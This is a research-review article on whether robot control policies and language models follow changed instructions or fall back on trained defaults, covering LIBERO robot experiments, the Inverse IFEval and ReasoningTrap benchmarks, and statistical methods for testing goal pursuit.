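In LIBERO's Object suite, Chen and colleagues tested whether the robot was replaying fixed coordinates. When they moved the target by 10 cm, the robot followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped the target with another object but kept the instruction the same, the robot kept to its source behaviour in 25 of 30 runs.

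They then made both changes in nine runs, swapping the objects and shifting the one that now stood in the target's old place. All nine times, the robot adjusted its reach to the shifted position and picked that object instead of the named one. It therefore used the camera to locate an object near the old place, but not to check what the object was. *LIBERO-PRO* instead reports rote repetition, in which the gripper heads for the old location even after small displacements.

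Even with a result of nine out of nine, the true rate could be as low as about two thirds. The test also can't show whether the arm went to the old place because of the scene or because of the unchanged instruction, so Zhang and colleagues needed a second test to separate the two.

### Replacing the state that guides the arm

π0.5 processes the image and the instruction together, and a separate part of the network reads the result to generate movement. Chen and colleagues examined this intermediate state in 45 Goal runs where the robot had done another trained task. For each run, they kept the image fixed and computed the state that each of the ten trained instructions would produce. The state from the altered instruction was closest to that of the task the robot actually did in 34 of the 45 runs. Comparing only the words of the instructions picked out that task in 22, and chance would give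 4.5. Shared wording thus accounts for a good part of the choice, but the state predicts it better.

To test whether the state controls the arm, they replaced it during runs in the Object suite. Each run began with a source task, and the researchers inserted the state that belonged to another task whose target was also on the table. They computed this state once, from the other task's first image and instruction, and inserted it every time the policy planned new movements. Control runs kept the source task's state. There were 50 pairs of tasks with four runs each:

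| Result | Control | Replaced state |
|---|---|---|
| Arm ended nearer the other task's target | 0 of 200 | 109 of 200 |
| Robot completed the source task | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Robot completed the other task | – | 0 of 200 |

The replacement clearly redirected the arm, and the same procedure worked on GR00T N1.7 in 121 of 200 runs. No run completed the other task, but this result is less informative because the inserted state never updated as the arm moved.

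For π0.5, all four runs ended nearer the other target in 25 pairs, and none did in 21. Most of the pairs that showed no shift in GR00T also showed none in π0.5, which suggests that something in the layouts is the cause. Li and colleagues point out in *ManipScope* that targets in this suite stand in only two places during training. If both tasks in a pair used the same place, even a fully effective replacement might send the arm to the source object, which now stands there. Splitting the results by place would test this.

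The inserted state also contained an image of the other task's scene, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Two other tests come closer to doing so. In the 45 Goal cases, Chen and colleagues kept the image fixed, inserted the state for each trained instruction and measured how the next planned movement changed. The change was closer in direction to demonstrations of the inserted task (an average cosine of 0.44, where 1 means the same direction) than to those of other tasks (0.18). On recorded frames from a real arm, replacing only the instruction redirected the planned movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while replacing only the image did so in about a fifth.

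### Teaching one instruction with two right actions

Adding more of the same demonstrations doesn't teach a policy to find the object instead of repeating a memorized movement. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original data, and each time its success rate after a swap or a new request was at least 34 percentage points lower than on the ordinary tasks.

Their remedy, equivariant counterfactual training (ECT), adds demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different action:

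1. A program mirrors or shifts the objects in a training scene.
2. It transforms the path of the gripper to match and replays it in the new scene.
3. It keeps the new demonstration if the replay completes the task.
4. Training uses each original demonstration and its counterpart in the same update.

The loss for a pair is the ordinary imitation loss added up over both:

L_ECT = L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′).

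The instruction ℓ is the same in both terms, so a policy that chose its movements from ℓ alone could not fit both. *CAST* instead kept the image fixed and varied the instruction.

In simulation, Chen and colleagues compared models with the same number of training steps. On a real arm, they trained each model on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or divided among four layouts.

| Test | Standard training | ECT data | ECT data with pairing |
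|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, swapped positions | 36% | 56% | 59% |
| Simulation, different task requested | 21% | 30% | 28% |
| Real arm, familiar layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Real arm, new positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Real arm, two cans swapped | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the gain comes from the data. Pairing added about 3 points after swaps in simulation and did not reliably help with new requests. For the swapped cans, the researchers used ECT models trained without the layout that matched the swap, so having seen that layout can't explain the result. The real-arm experiment included no model trained on four arbitrary layouts, so it doesn't show that mirrored layouts work better than others, and varying where the objects stand may be enough.

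The robot's choices also changed in the same 381 tests. Familiar behaviour fell from 69% of runs to 47%, and correct or near-correct runs rose from 27% to 48%. However, this comparison used the publicly released π0.5. Its language network had also been trained, while the ECT model's was kept frozen, so the difference can't all be credited to ECT.

The first version of ECT for the Object suite mirrored scenes front to back, which severely reduced success on ordinary tasks. Left-right mirroring kept ordinary success at 93%, and shifting the objects after a front-back mirror brought it to 97%. In these small trials, success after a swap was still only 1% to 2%. Making the two scenes easy to tell apart therefore prevented the damage to ordinary tasks, but was not enough to make the policy target the named object.

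The ECT model also learned only the distinctions in its data. In Spatial, when the instruction named a new destination, the official model still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 runs, and the ECT model did so in 3. But when the instruction named a new object, both models still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in training names the same black bowl, and mirroring the scene doesn't change that, so the policy didn't need to use the object's name in those scenes.

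### Ignored words or words that select a task

Fang and colleagues attribute default outcomes to the scene, and the gap between faithful and biased scores in LIBERO-CF fits that account. An experiment in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) also fits it. The robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten runs after the researchers changed "pear" to "peach" in the instruction. It grasped the target in only 3 of 18 runs when they kept the instruction the same and swapped the target with another object.

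The swap doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because a policy that looks up movements by instruction would also return to the old place. The change of fruit is better evidence that the robot ignored the word, but a lookup policy could behave the same way if the closest training instruction was still the one about the pear.

Much of the disagreement may come from testing the policy in different scenes and at different moments. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, changed the instruction while the robot was moving. In one test, the instruction specified which of two identical bowls to fetch. π0 and π0.5 followed a switch at the start in all 80 runs, but a switch 15 steps later in only 2 of 80. The gripper typically closed on a bowl 20 to 40 steps after the later switch, so the robot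 had usually stopped responding to new instructions well before it touched anything.

Their explanation extends the argument about scenes to the robot's own movement. Let χ be everything the policy can observe apart from the instruction, including the arm's recent motion. Once the arm is heading for one bowl, χ identifies the task, and in the training data

I(A; L | χ) = 0.

The instruction L then adds no information about the action A. A policy that ignores L from this point on has the same training loss as one that uses it. More demonstrations of the same kind don't change this, because each has a single instruction from start to finish. If the first image already identifies the task, L adds no information for almost the whole run. That would reconcile Fang and colleagues' results in one-task scenes with those of Chen and colleagues in Goal.

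Li, Liu and colleagues' tests on Goal support this explanation. π0.5 followed all 64 instruction switches made at the start. After 20 steps, it followed only 12 of 48 switches to a different object. But when only the destination changed, it followed all 48 switches made up to step 40 and 14 of 16 at step 60. The destination remained undecided until the arm was carrying the bowl, so a new instruction could still change it. All these instructions came from training, so the tests show when language can select a familiar task, but not whether the robot can carry out a new one.

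They also measured how much of the required change of direction a new instruction produces:

ρ = (Δ · d*) / ‖d*‖².

Here Δ is the change in the planned movement and d* is the change needed for the new task. ρ is 1 for a full redirection and 0 for none. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' measure, ρ accounts for the direction of the change. In one run with the two bowls, ρ was 0.13 shortly before the switch, although attention to the instruction in the part that generates movement was still at 92% of its starting level.

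### Misread requests

A robot might also use the instruction but misunderstand it. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, sorted the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 tasks that neither model had trained on. These tasks use new instructions in partly familiar scenes.

| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread spatial reference | 47% | 50% |
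| Wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Right target, inaccurate movement | 23% | 22% |
| Later step abandoned | 5% | 7% |

In the largest group, the instruction identifies an object by its relative position. For example, when asked for "the middle bowl", the robot takes the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row on the table.

The percentages are shares of instructions, not of runs, so an instruction that failed once counts as much as one that always failed. One annotator assigned all the labels, and some of them depended on how the instruction was worded. When a robot took the wrong object, the annotator labeled the failure a misunderstanding if the instruction had described the object's relative position, and a perception failure if it had named the object directly. Kwon and colleagues did not record whether the robot had taken an object it usually handled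 in training, so some of these misunderstandings could be default outcomes.

A single word can make a policy fail. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a stove in every run when told to "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of runs when told to "switch on the hot plate". Deliberately convoluted wording cut its success on trained tasks from 97% to 47%, whereas the milder rewordings that Chen and colleagues used lowered it by less than two points in any suite. On tasks not included in fine-tuning, convoluted wording made no measurable difference. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy attends to language only where it was trained to.

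In a lookup policy, such a misreading would have Δ_k = 1 and Δ_a = 0, a combination missing from Chen and colleagues' table. The old action is still right, but the new wording makes the policy retrieve a different one. "Misreads the request" and "picks another familiar task" could then describe the same run. Watts and Cui measured only success, so their results don't show whether the robot that failed to switch on the hot plate did something else competently.

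The fault may also arise after the language has been processed. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when a paraphrase makes a policy fail, the correct task can still be recovered from its language network, but the part that generates actions mishandles it. Similarly, the probes of Jiang and colleagues could nearly always recover the requested object's name. Neither finding establishes how a policy interprets "middle" or "back", which depends on the camera's view as well as the word.

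To test spatial references, an experimenter could ask for the front, middle and back bowls in turn, from the same starting state. If the robot always takes the same bowl, it is ignoring the word. If its choice changes with the word but is wrong, the word has some effect. Moving the bowls would then help show whether the robot is misreading a position in the image or going to a place it remembers from training.

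## Language models instructed against a trained convention

Language models can fall back on what they did most often in training, much as robot models repeat a trained task. Suppose someone gives a chatbot five easy quiz questions and tells it to get only one right. Training mostly rewarded correct answers, so the instruction asks for something the model has learned to avoid. Its reply can go three ways:

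- **Compliance:** it gets exactly one question right, which is a faithful outcome.
- **The conventional answer:** it gets all five right, which is a default outcome.
- **Neither:** it gets two right, for example, probably because it tried to follow the instruction and miscounted.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the ByteDance model Doubao-1.6-Thinking was asked for wrong answers to quiz questions and gave five correct ones. Quiz questions suit a dissociation design well because the number of correct answers shows whether the model followed the instruction or its training, and a model that ignored the instruction would almost never comply by accident.

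### Eight kinds of unusual request

Inverse IFEval is a benchmark of 1,012 such requests, half in English and half in Chinese. They fall into eight categories:

- **Question Correction:** a multiple-choice question has no correct option, and the model should point this out.
- **Intentional Textual Flaws:** the text must contain a set number of typos or other errors.
- **Code without Comments:** the program must work but contain no explanatory notes.
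- **Counter-Conventional Formatting:** the model must give ten pieces of advice, say, without a list or paragraph breaks.
- **Deliberately Incorrect Answers:** the model must get a set number of easy questions wrong.
- **Instructional Induction:** a question resembles a classic problem but asks for something simpler. In one, two runners with different speeds run to the end of a 400-metre path, and the model has to say how far each ran.
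- **Mid-turn Instruction Modification:** the user withdraws a request and replaces it within the same message.
- **Counterfactual Answering:** the model must answer from a passage that contains a falsehood, such as that H.G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*.

The researchers looked for conventions in widely used datasets for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. They then reversed those conventions. Experts wrote the first requests, language models generated many more, and experts checked the results and wrote scoring rules for each one.

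Another language model grades the answers. On answers that human experts had already scored, the first version of this judge was right 88% of the time. Choosing a separate judge for each category and giving it better instructions raised this to 98%. That figure may be slightly too high if the same answers were used both to choose the judges and to test them.

### Scores and failed answers

These are some of the scores, out of 100. The last two columns are for the English requests.

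| Model | All, English | All, Chinese | Question Correction | Deliberately Incorrect Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 75.7 | 76.5 | 56.7 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 73.7 | 76.0 | 60.0 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 74.5 | 53.3 | 86.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 67.2 | 73.8 | 29.6 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2 | 70.6 | 5.9 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 40.3 | 43.3 | 34.8 | 21.9 |
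| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 35.9 | 17.8 | 0.0 |

How well a model follows ordinary instructions does not predict its Inverse IFEval score well. Qwen3-235B's instruct version ranked 5th among the tested models on IFEval, an earlier benchmark of conventional instructions, but 15th on Inverse IFEval.

Chen and colleagues labelled robot runs by the task carried out, but this benchmark's scores don't separate conventional answers from other failures. The printed failures include both kinds. Claude 4 Opus was told to write three sentences with one, two and three typos, and it put four in the last. Its answer was clearly an attempt to comply, yet it counts as a failure just as Doubao's five correct answers, which followed the convention, do.

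The default outcome is clearer in a cup problem. A full cup of water weighs 150 grams, and after someone pours out two thirds of the water it weighs 100. The empty cup therefore weighs 75 grams, but the answer options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude 4 Opus worked out 75, noted that it wasn't an option, and chose 45 as a reasonable middle value. Inability can't explain that choice, because the model had already found the correct answer.

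DeepSeek-V3.1's score of zero for deliberately incorrect answers also suggests a trained convention. A model that tried to comply but often miscounted would sometimes have got the number right. It probably answered the questions normally, but confirming this would require a sample of its answers. In Chinese, it scored 26.2 in the same category, so the strength of a habit may depend on the language of the request. An average over both languages would hide this.

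Accidental compliance is a bigger problem in other categories. For example, one prompt is for a MySQL command that exports a database, with no comments in the code. The command often fits on one line, so a model might leave it uncommented even if comments were allowed. Sending the same request without the ban would measure how often that happens.

To see whether models could do better, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each request and kept the best. Four of the five models they tried then scored around 90 or higher. This suggests models can often comply even when they usually don't. But keeping the best of 32 answers also gives marking errors more chances to raise the score. If the judge wrongly passed 2% of failed answers, independently each time, a request the model always failed would still have about a 48% chance of passing at least once.

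### Newer models

ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page reports more recent scores on Inverse IFEval. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.9, Gemini 3 Pro 79.6, ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Pro 78.9, Claude Opus 4.5 72.4 and GPT-5.2 72.3. The best model in the original tests, o3, averaged 76.1 over the two languages, so the top score rose by about five points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored lower than its earlier GPT-5, which had averaged 74.9.

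The gap had therefore narrowed only slightly. ByteDance Seed helped create the benchmark and also ran the newer tests, so these scores are not independent. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) repeats the smaller models' scores but comes from the same company. The Seed2.0 models are the only ones in this comparison that date from 2026. A later version of ByteDance Seed's page adds GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but omits Inverse IFEval, so it doesn't show whether those two models do better on it.

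A higher score would also be hard to interpret now that the benchmark is public, because developers can train on its requests or similar ones. A model trained to write exactly three typos may follow that instruction without getting any better at resisting other conventions.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer applies. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. The mathematics problems are adapted from AIME, an American school competition, and MATH500, a standard set of test problems.

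One of the puzzles concerns twelve coins. According to a rumour, one coin is heavier than the others, and the solver has a perfect balance scale for finding it. The puzzle then adds that all the coins are in fact identical, and asks which one is heavier. The replies can be sorted as follows:

| Result | Answer |
|---|---|
| Compliance | None of them, because they all weigh the same |
| Conventional answer | A weighing plan, such as four coins against four and then the remaining candidates against each other |
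| Neither | An arbitrary coin, or no usable answer |

In another puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and produced the Fibonacci sequence. In a third puzzle, the text includes a statement that the problem is not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated this statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

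Jang and colleagues did not count how many answers restored the familiar version, and their error rates give only an upper limit on how often this happened. Qwen3-32B, when reasoning, got 37.2% of its puzzle attempts right, so it restored the familiar puzzle in at most 62.8% of them.

They did measure how closely the working resembled the familiar solution. They split the working into paragraphs r₁ to r_p and compared each with the solution to the original problem and the solution to the altered one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution:

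S = (1/p) Σᵢ 1[cos(rᵢ, r_orig) > cos(rᵢ, r_mod)].

Here cos is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the texts. Accuracy hardly changed while S was below about 40% but fell sharply above that. The ratio can't show which problem the final answer addressed, because a model might discuss the familiar solution at length and then reject it.

A model might also fail because it overlooked the changed condition. Jang and colleagues therefore calculated accuracy only for runs in which a judge found evidence that the model had understood it:

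p-pass@1 = Σₖ pₖ · 1[answer k is correct] / Σₖ pₖ,

where pₖ is 1 if run k passed this check and 0 otherwise. Qwen3-32B passed in 96% of its puzzle attempts with reasoning, but only 38% of those attempts ended in the right answer. The check was lenient, however. The judge looked for any similarity between the first 15 paragraphs and the steps of the correct solution, and some of those steps only restate the condition. A model could pass by repeating the question.

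### When reasoning helps the convention win

Jang and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning. Their accuracy on the altered problems was:

| Model | Puzzles, without → with reasoning | AIME, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% → 37.2% | 43.4% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% → 38.0% | 42.7% → 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% → 52.8% | 50.7% → 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.0% → 50.6% | 45.6% → 39.7% |
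| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% → 65.6% | 52.2% → 46.1% |

Reasoning greatly lowered both Qwen3 models' scores but barely changed Gemini's on the puzzles. The 80 puzzles come from only ten basic ideas, which limits their variety.

The mathematics results are less reliable because some of the answer keys are wrong. Of the six altered problems that Jang and colleagues print, three have faults. One asks for the solutions of

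(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2,

and the key accepts both x = 3 and x = −1, although −1 makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible positive value of a fraction, but the stated conditions allow

(1·5·6 − 2·3·4) / (7·8·9) = 1/84.

A third problem is to find the least value of a sum that has no least value, because one of its terms can be any number above 1. Six examples are too few to show how common such faults are. But a model that solves a problem correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so careful reasoning could look like stubbornness. The puzzles have much simpler answers and are better evidence on this point.

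Reasoning generally helped on Inverse IFEval. Qwen3-235B's thinking version scored 54.2 in English, against 40.3 for the instruct version. The researchers suggest that thinking lets a model reflect on habits acquired in fine-tuning. On Question Correction, however, the thinking version scored lower than the instruct version, with 5.9 against 34.8 in English and 17.0 against 45.2 in Chinese. These scores look more like those of Jang and colleagues.

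The type of request may explain the difference. A model asked for three typos can use its reasoning to count them, but when a question contains an odd condition or lacks a correct option, the model can use its reasoning to decide that the user must have meant something else. But o3 and GPT-5 did comparatively well on Question Correction, so this doesn't happen to every reasoning model. Jang and colleagues also found that o4-mini did better on the altered mathematics when it reasoned for longer.

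### What training made frequent

A researcher who fine-tunes a robot model can count how often each task appears with each scene, but developers of commercial language models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer which answers were frequent. *Inverse IFEval* takes its conventions from other datasets and from the researchers' experience with annotation, and these conventions may not hold equally for every model tested.

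Some requests may have been less unusual than others. In English, Qwen3-235B's instruct version scored 85.4 on code without comments but only 21.7 on counter-conventional formatting. Users may often ask for code alone, so training could have included many examples of that instruction. Or leaving out comments may be easier.

An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by creating the habit. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this with a version of the A-not-B test from developmental psychology. In the original test, an infant repeatedly finds a toy under box A, watches someone hide it under box B, and still reaches for A. Han and colleagues showed language models 3 to 25 two-option questions whose answer was always A, then asked one whose answer was B.

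With 25 arithmetic examples, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 36% under ordinary examples to 6%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model must have chosen A almost every time. The larger Llama 3 70B fell only from 28% to 24%. Qwen1.5-7B rose from 86% to 92%, but its accuracy dropped when the researchers relabelled the options C and D. They suspect that it already preferred one of the letters A and B, so an unknown habit from training affected even this test.

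The frequency of each answer is known exactly here, but the habit exists only in the prompt. A model that answers A may have treated the examples as a pattern to continue, which is often what users want. To study a habit learned in training, an experimenter could fine-tune a model on a set of answers in which a known share, say 99%, use bullet points, and then ask it for plain paragraphs.

### Reasonable readings of odd requests

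People make typos, and a helpful assistant often corrects them. If a problem closely resembles a famous one except for a condition that makes it trivial, that condition is plausibly a typo. A conventional answer may come from a sensible guess about what the user wanted.

Some items are also ambiguous even without a suspected typo. GPT-OSS-120B failed a request to avoid "bullet point format" because it used a numbered list, which some users would accept. In one of Jang and colleagues' puzzles, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, and the attendant has to make room. The expected answer is to use an empty space. Moving every car along by one, as in the familiar version where the garage is full, would also work. It takes more work than necessary, but it is wrong only if the question asks for the simplest method.

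To test this explanation, Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow the instructions as written. They tried three versions of this hint and ran the original problems as controls. Separately, they forced the model to answer after about 2,000 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning.

| Condition | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
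|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 29.6% | 72.8% | 30.6% | 85.5% |
| Hint (range of three versions) | 36.0–42.7% | 69.9–75.7% | 32.0–40.5% | 85.0–87.0% |
| Reasoning cut short | 51.5% | 28.7% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

The hints raised accuracy on the altered problems by 1 to 13 points, and the smaller gains could be due to chance. Suspected typos may therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not most. Cutting the reasoning short helped much more on altered AIME problems but severely hurt performance on the originals, so it isn't a general remedy.

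The original problems show that the model has the mathematical skill, but they are a weak competence control for the altered ones because they are public and the model may have seen their solutions in training. A more informative control would keep the changed condition and remove the resemblance to a famous puzzle. For example, an experimenter could say that twelve parcels weigh exactly the same and ask which is heaviest. If the model gets this right but produces a weighing plan for the coins, its familiarity with the puzzle probably caused the error.

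Scoring could also distinguish replies that flag a possible mistake in the request from replies that silently answer a different question. A model might reply that the coins are identical, so none is heavier, and then add the solution to the usual puzzle in case the user meant that. The user gets the answer to the question as written and can ignore the rest. If the reply gives only the weighing plan, the user has to work out that it answers a different question.

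## What counts as evidence that an agent pursues the goal it was given

An agent that reaches the given goal in a conflict trial may have pursued it, but it may also have got there by accident or favoured that goal for some other reason. An agent that misses the goal may have been unable to reach it. A conflict test needs six checks to deal with these possibilities.

| Check | What it rules out |
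|---|---|
| The two goals require different actions | An agent succeeds by repeating its usual behaviour |
| The held-out goal is feasible | An agent fails because nothing it could do would work |
| A competence control exists | An agent fails because it lacks the skill |
| The experimenter knows the base rate | An agent reaches the goal by accident |
| The two goals swap roles across trials | An agent favours one object or place whatever the request |
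| Changing only the instruction redirects the agent | The layout or some other cue produces the right choice |

For rats and game agents that receive no instruction, the last check means moving the reward and seeing whether the agent follows it.

### Setting up the trials

An experimenter can carry out the first two checks before testing the agent. In a maze, a program can find the shortest route to each goal and the square where the routes split. For robots, a program given every object's location can attempt each new request, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

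The competence control and the base rate need separate trials. For example, Fang and colleagues used scenes without the usual object for the competence control, and Langosco and colleagues used levels with an invisible coin for the base rate. A high proxy return can't replace the competence control, because it shows only that the agent can still navigate.

Swapping which goal is frequent and which is held out guards against mistaking a preference for one goal for a response to the request. Suppose a robot has usually handled the bowl in one set of scenes and the mug in another. The experimenter asks for the mug in 50 trials with the first set and for the bowl in 50 trials with the second. If the robot takes the requested object 15 times in each set, it has no obvious favourite. If it takes the requested mug 28 times and the requested bowl twice, the total is still 30 out of 100, but the robot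 probably just prefers mugs.

For the last check, the experimenter restarts the agent from the same state and changes only the instruction. Some agents would behave differently on a second attempt anyway, so the experimenter also has to repeat the original instruction. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, ran one vision-language-action model (VLA) twice from the same 500 starting states with nothing deliberately changed, and 4% of the runs had a different result. So if a new instruction changed the result in 4% of runs, that would not be evidence that the robot had responded to it.

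### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter runs 100 conflict trials, which end as follows:

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Faithful | 30 |
| Default | 55 |
| Other goal | 5 |
| Capability failure | 10 |

The faithful rate is 30%, but another 100 trials would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

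(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 22% to 40%.

Suppose a control shows that an agent indifferent to the given goal would still reach it in 15% of trials. Such an agent would reach it 30 or more times out of 100 only about once in 10,000 experiments, so chance is a poor explanation for the result. But some of the 30 successes were probably accidents. If q is the share of trials in which the agent pursued the given goal, then

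0.30 = q + (1 − q) × 0.15,

q = (0.30 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.18.

The agent therefore pursued the given goal in about 18% of trials. Applying the same correction to both ends of the Wilson interval gives a range of about 8% to 29%.

This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The agent always succeeds when it pursues the given goal.** If the competence control shows that it succeeds only 80% of the time, the equation becomes 0.30 = 0.80q + 0.15(1 − q), and q rises to about 23%.
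- **The base rate applies to all the other trials.** An agent heading for the frequent goal may run into the given one less often than an indifferent agent would. If it did so in only 5% of those trials, q would be about 26%.
- **The base rate is exact.** If it came from 15 accidental successes in 100 control trials, its own 95% interval would run from about 9% to 23%. Across that range, q would vary between about 23% and 9%, even with the faithful rate fixed at 30%.
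- **The trials are independent.** Ten runs in each of ten scenes provide less information than 100 runs in different scenes, because runs in the same scene tend to end the same way.

The last assumption can matter a great deal. Li, Tan and colleagues found that rewording the instruction cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an earlier version of OpenVLA-OFT, by 38 percentage points on LIBERO's Spatial suite. The 95% interval for this drop was 31 to 45 points when they treated the suite's ten tasks as fixed, and 22 to 53 points when they allowed for a different choice of tasks.

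The 18% estimate, even if sound, is an average, and the agent might follow nearly every request in a few scenes and none in the rest. The experimenter should therefore also report results for each scene. Some of the ten capability failures may have begun as attempts to reach the given goal. Recording the agent's first committed move would help to identify them.

### Failing the old task without following the new one

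Li, Tan and colleagues tested how much a robot's success depends on its instruction. They placed three VLAs in familiar LIBERO scenes and gave them the training instruction for another task in the same suite, but still scored the scene's original task. From the results they calculated the language share:

language share = (S_correct − S_wrong) / S_correct.

S_correct and S_wrong are the robot's success rates on the original task when it is given the correct instruction and the wrong instruction, respectively. The share is 0% if the wrong instruction doesn't change the success rate and 100% if the robot never completes the original task when given the wrong instruction.

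| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23% | 2% | 100% | 8% |
| π0.5 | 27% | 67% | 100% | 39% |
| OpenVLA | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

A low share is good evidence of default behaviour if the wrong instruction was feasible. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 98.0% of runs with the correct instruction and 96.4% with the wrong one, so changing the name of the target had almost no effect.

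A high share is much harder to interpret. The researchers did not score the task that the wrong instruction requested, so a robot would have a share of 100% whether it always did that task, always did a third task, or always froze. Li, Tan and colleagues describe the share as an upper bound on how much of the robot's success requires the instruction, because a wrong instruction can also mislead a robot that could have succeeded without one.

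Their executability check makes this problem clear. They used the benchmark's task definitions to find out whether every object and fixture that the new task needed was present in the scene:

- On Spatial and Goal, everything was present for all ten pairs of scene and instruction.
- On Object, four of the ten instructions named a target that was absent. In the other six scenes, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task in 96.0% of runs and OpenVLA in 2.0%, so the absent targets do not explain the results.
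- On Long, none of the new instructions was feasible.

OpenVLA therefore had a language share of 100% on Long without a single new request that it could have carried out.

The check is also weaker than having a program or a person attempt the task. Spatial instructions pick out one of two identical bowls by its position, for example between a plate and a ramekin (a small dish). A scene containing the plate, the ramekin and both bowls would pass the check even if neither bowl were between the plate and the ramekin.

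π0.5's results on Object illustrate how far apart the two measures can be. Its language share was 67%, but when Jiang and colleagues asked it for a different object in that suite's scenes, it completed the new task in only 11.5% of runs. The two studies used different instructions, so the figures are not directly comparable. Scoring both tasks in every run would give the comparison directly, and labelling the remaining runs would show what else the robot did.

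### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues formally distinguished goal misgeneralization from capability failure using a framework from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A "device" is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "turn left at a wall". An "agent" is a system described by the goal its actions serve.

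Some things fit a description as a device much better than a description as an agent with a goal, or the reverse. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "start heating when the temperature is too low", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

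To make the comparison precise, let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of moves and observations in one run. The probability of τ under each description is an average over many possible goals R or many possible rules d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over goals R,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over rules d.

The weights η express how plausible each goal or rule was before anyone saw the run. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

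P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)).

By the definition that Langosco and colleagues use, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in the test but p_agent is on average greater than p_device for its runs. They checked the definition on four kinds of scripted movement in a 20×20 gridworld:

| Scripted movement | −log p_agent | −log p_device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
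| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, except along one memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

A lower value of −log p means that the description makes the run more probable. The criterion separates the capability failure in the last row from competent movement, but it gives the same probability of 0.9999 to a run that reaches the real goal and one that goes to the old place. It shows that a run looks goal-directed, and identifying the goal takes another step:

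P(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R).

In a hypothetical example, an agent has four possible moves at each step. It makes the best move for its goal 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, so each of those has a probability of about 3.3%. While the same move is best for both the given goal and the frequent training goal, a step provides no evidence about which one the agent is pursuing. Once the best moves differ, each step towards the frequent goal multiplies the odds that the agent is pursuing it rather than the given goal by 0.9/0.033, or about 27. Three such steps multiply the odds by 27³, or nearly 20,000.

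The calculation assumes that the agent keeps one goal throughout. Orseau and colleagues also allow for an agent that changes its goal partway, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Langosco and colleagues left this out, so their version would not work as well for a run in which the agent first headed towards one goal and ended at another.

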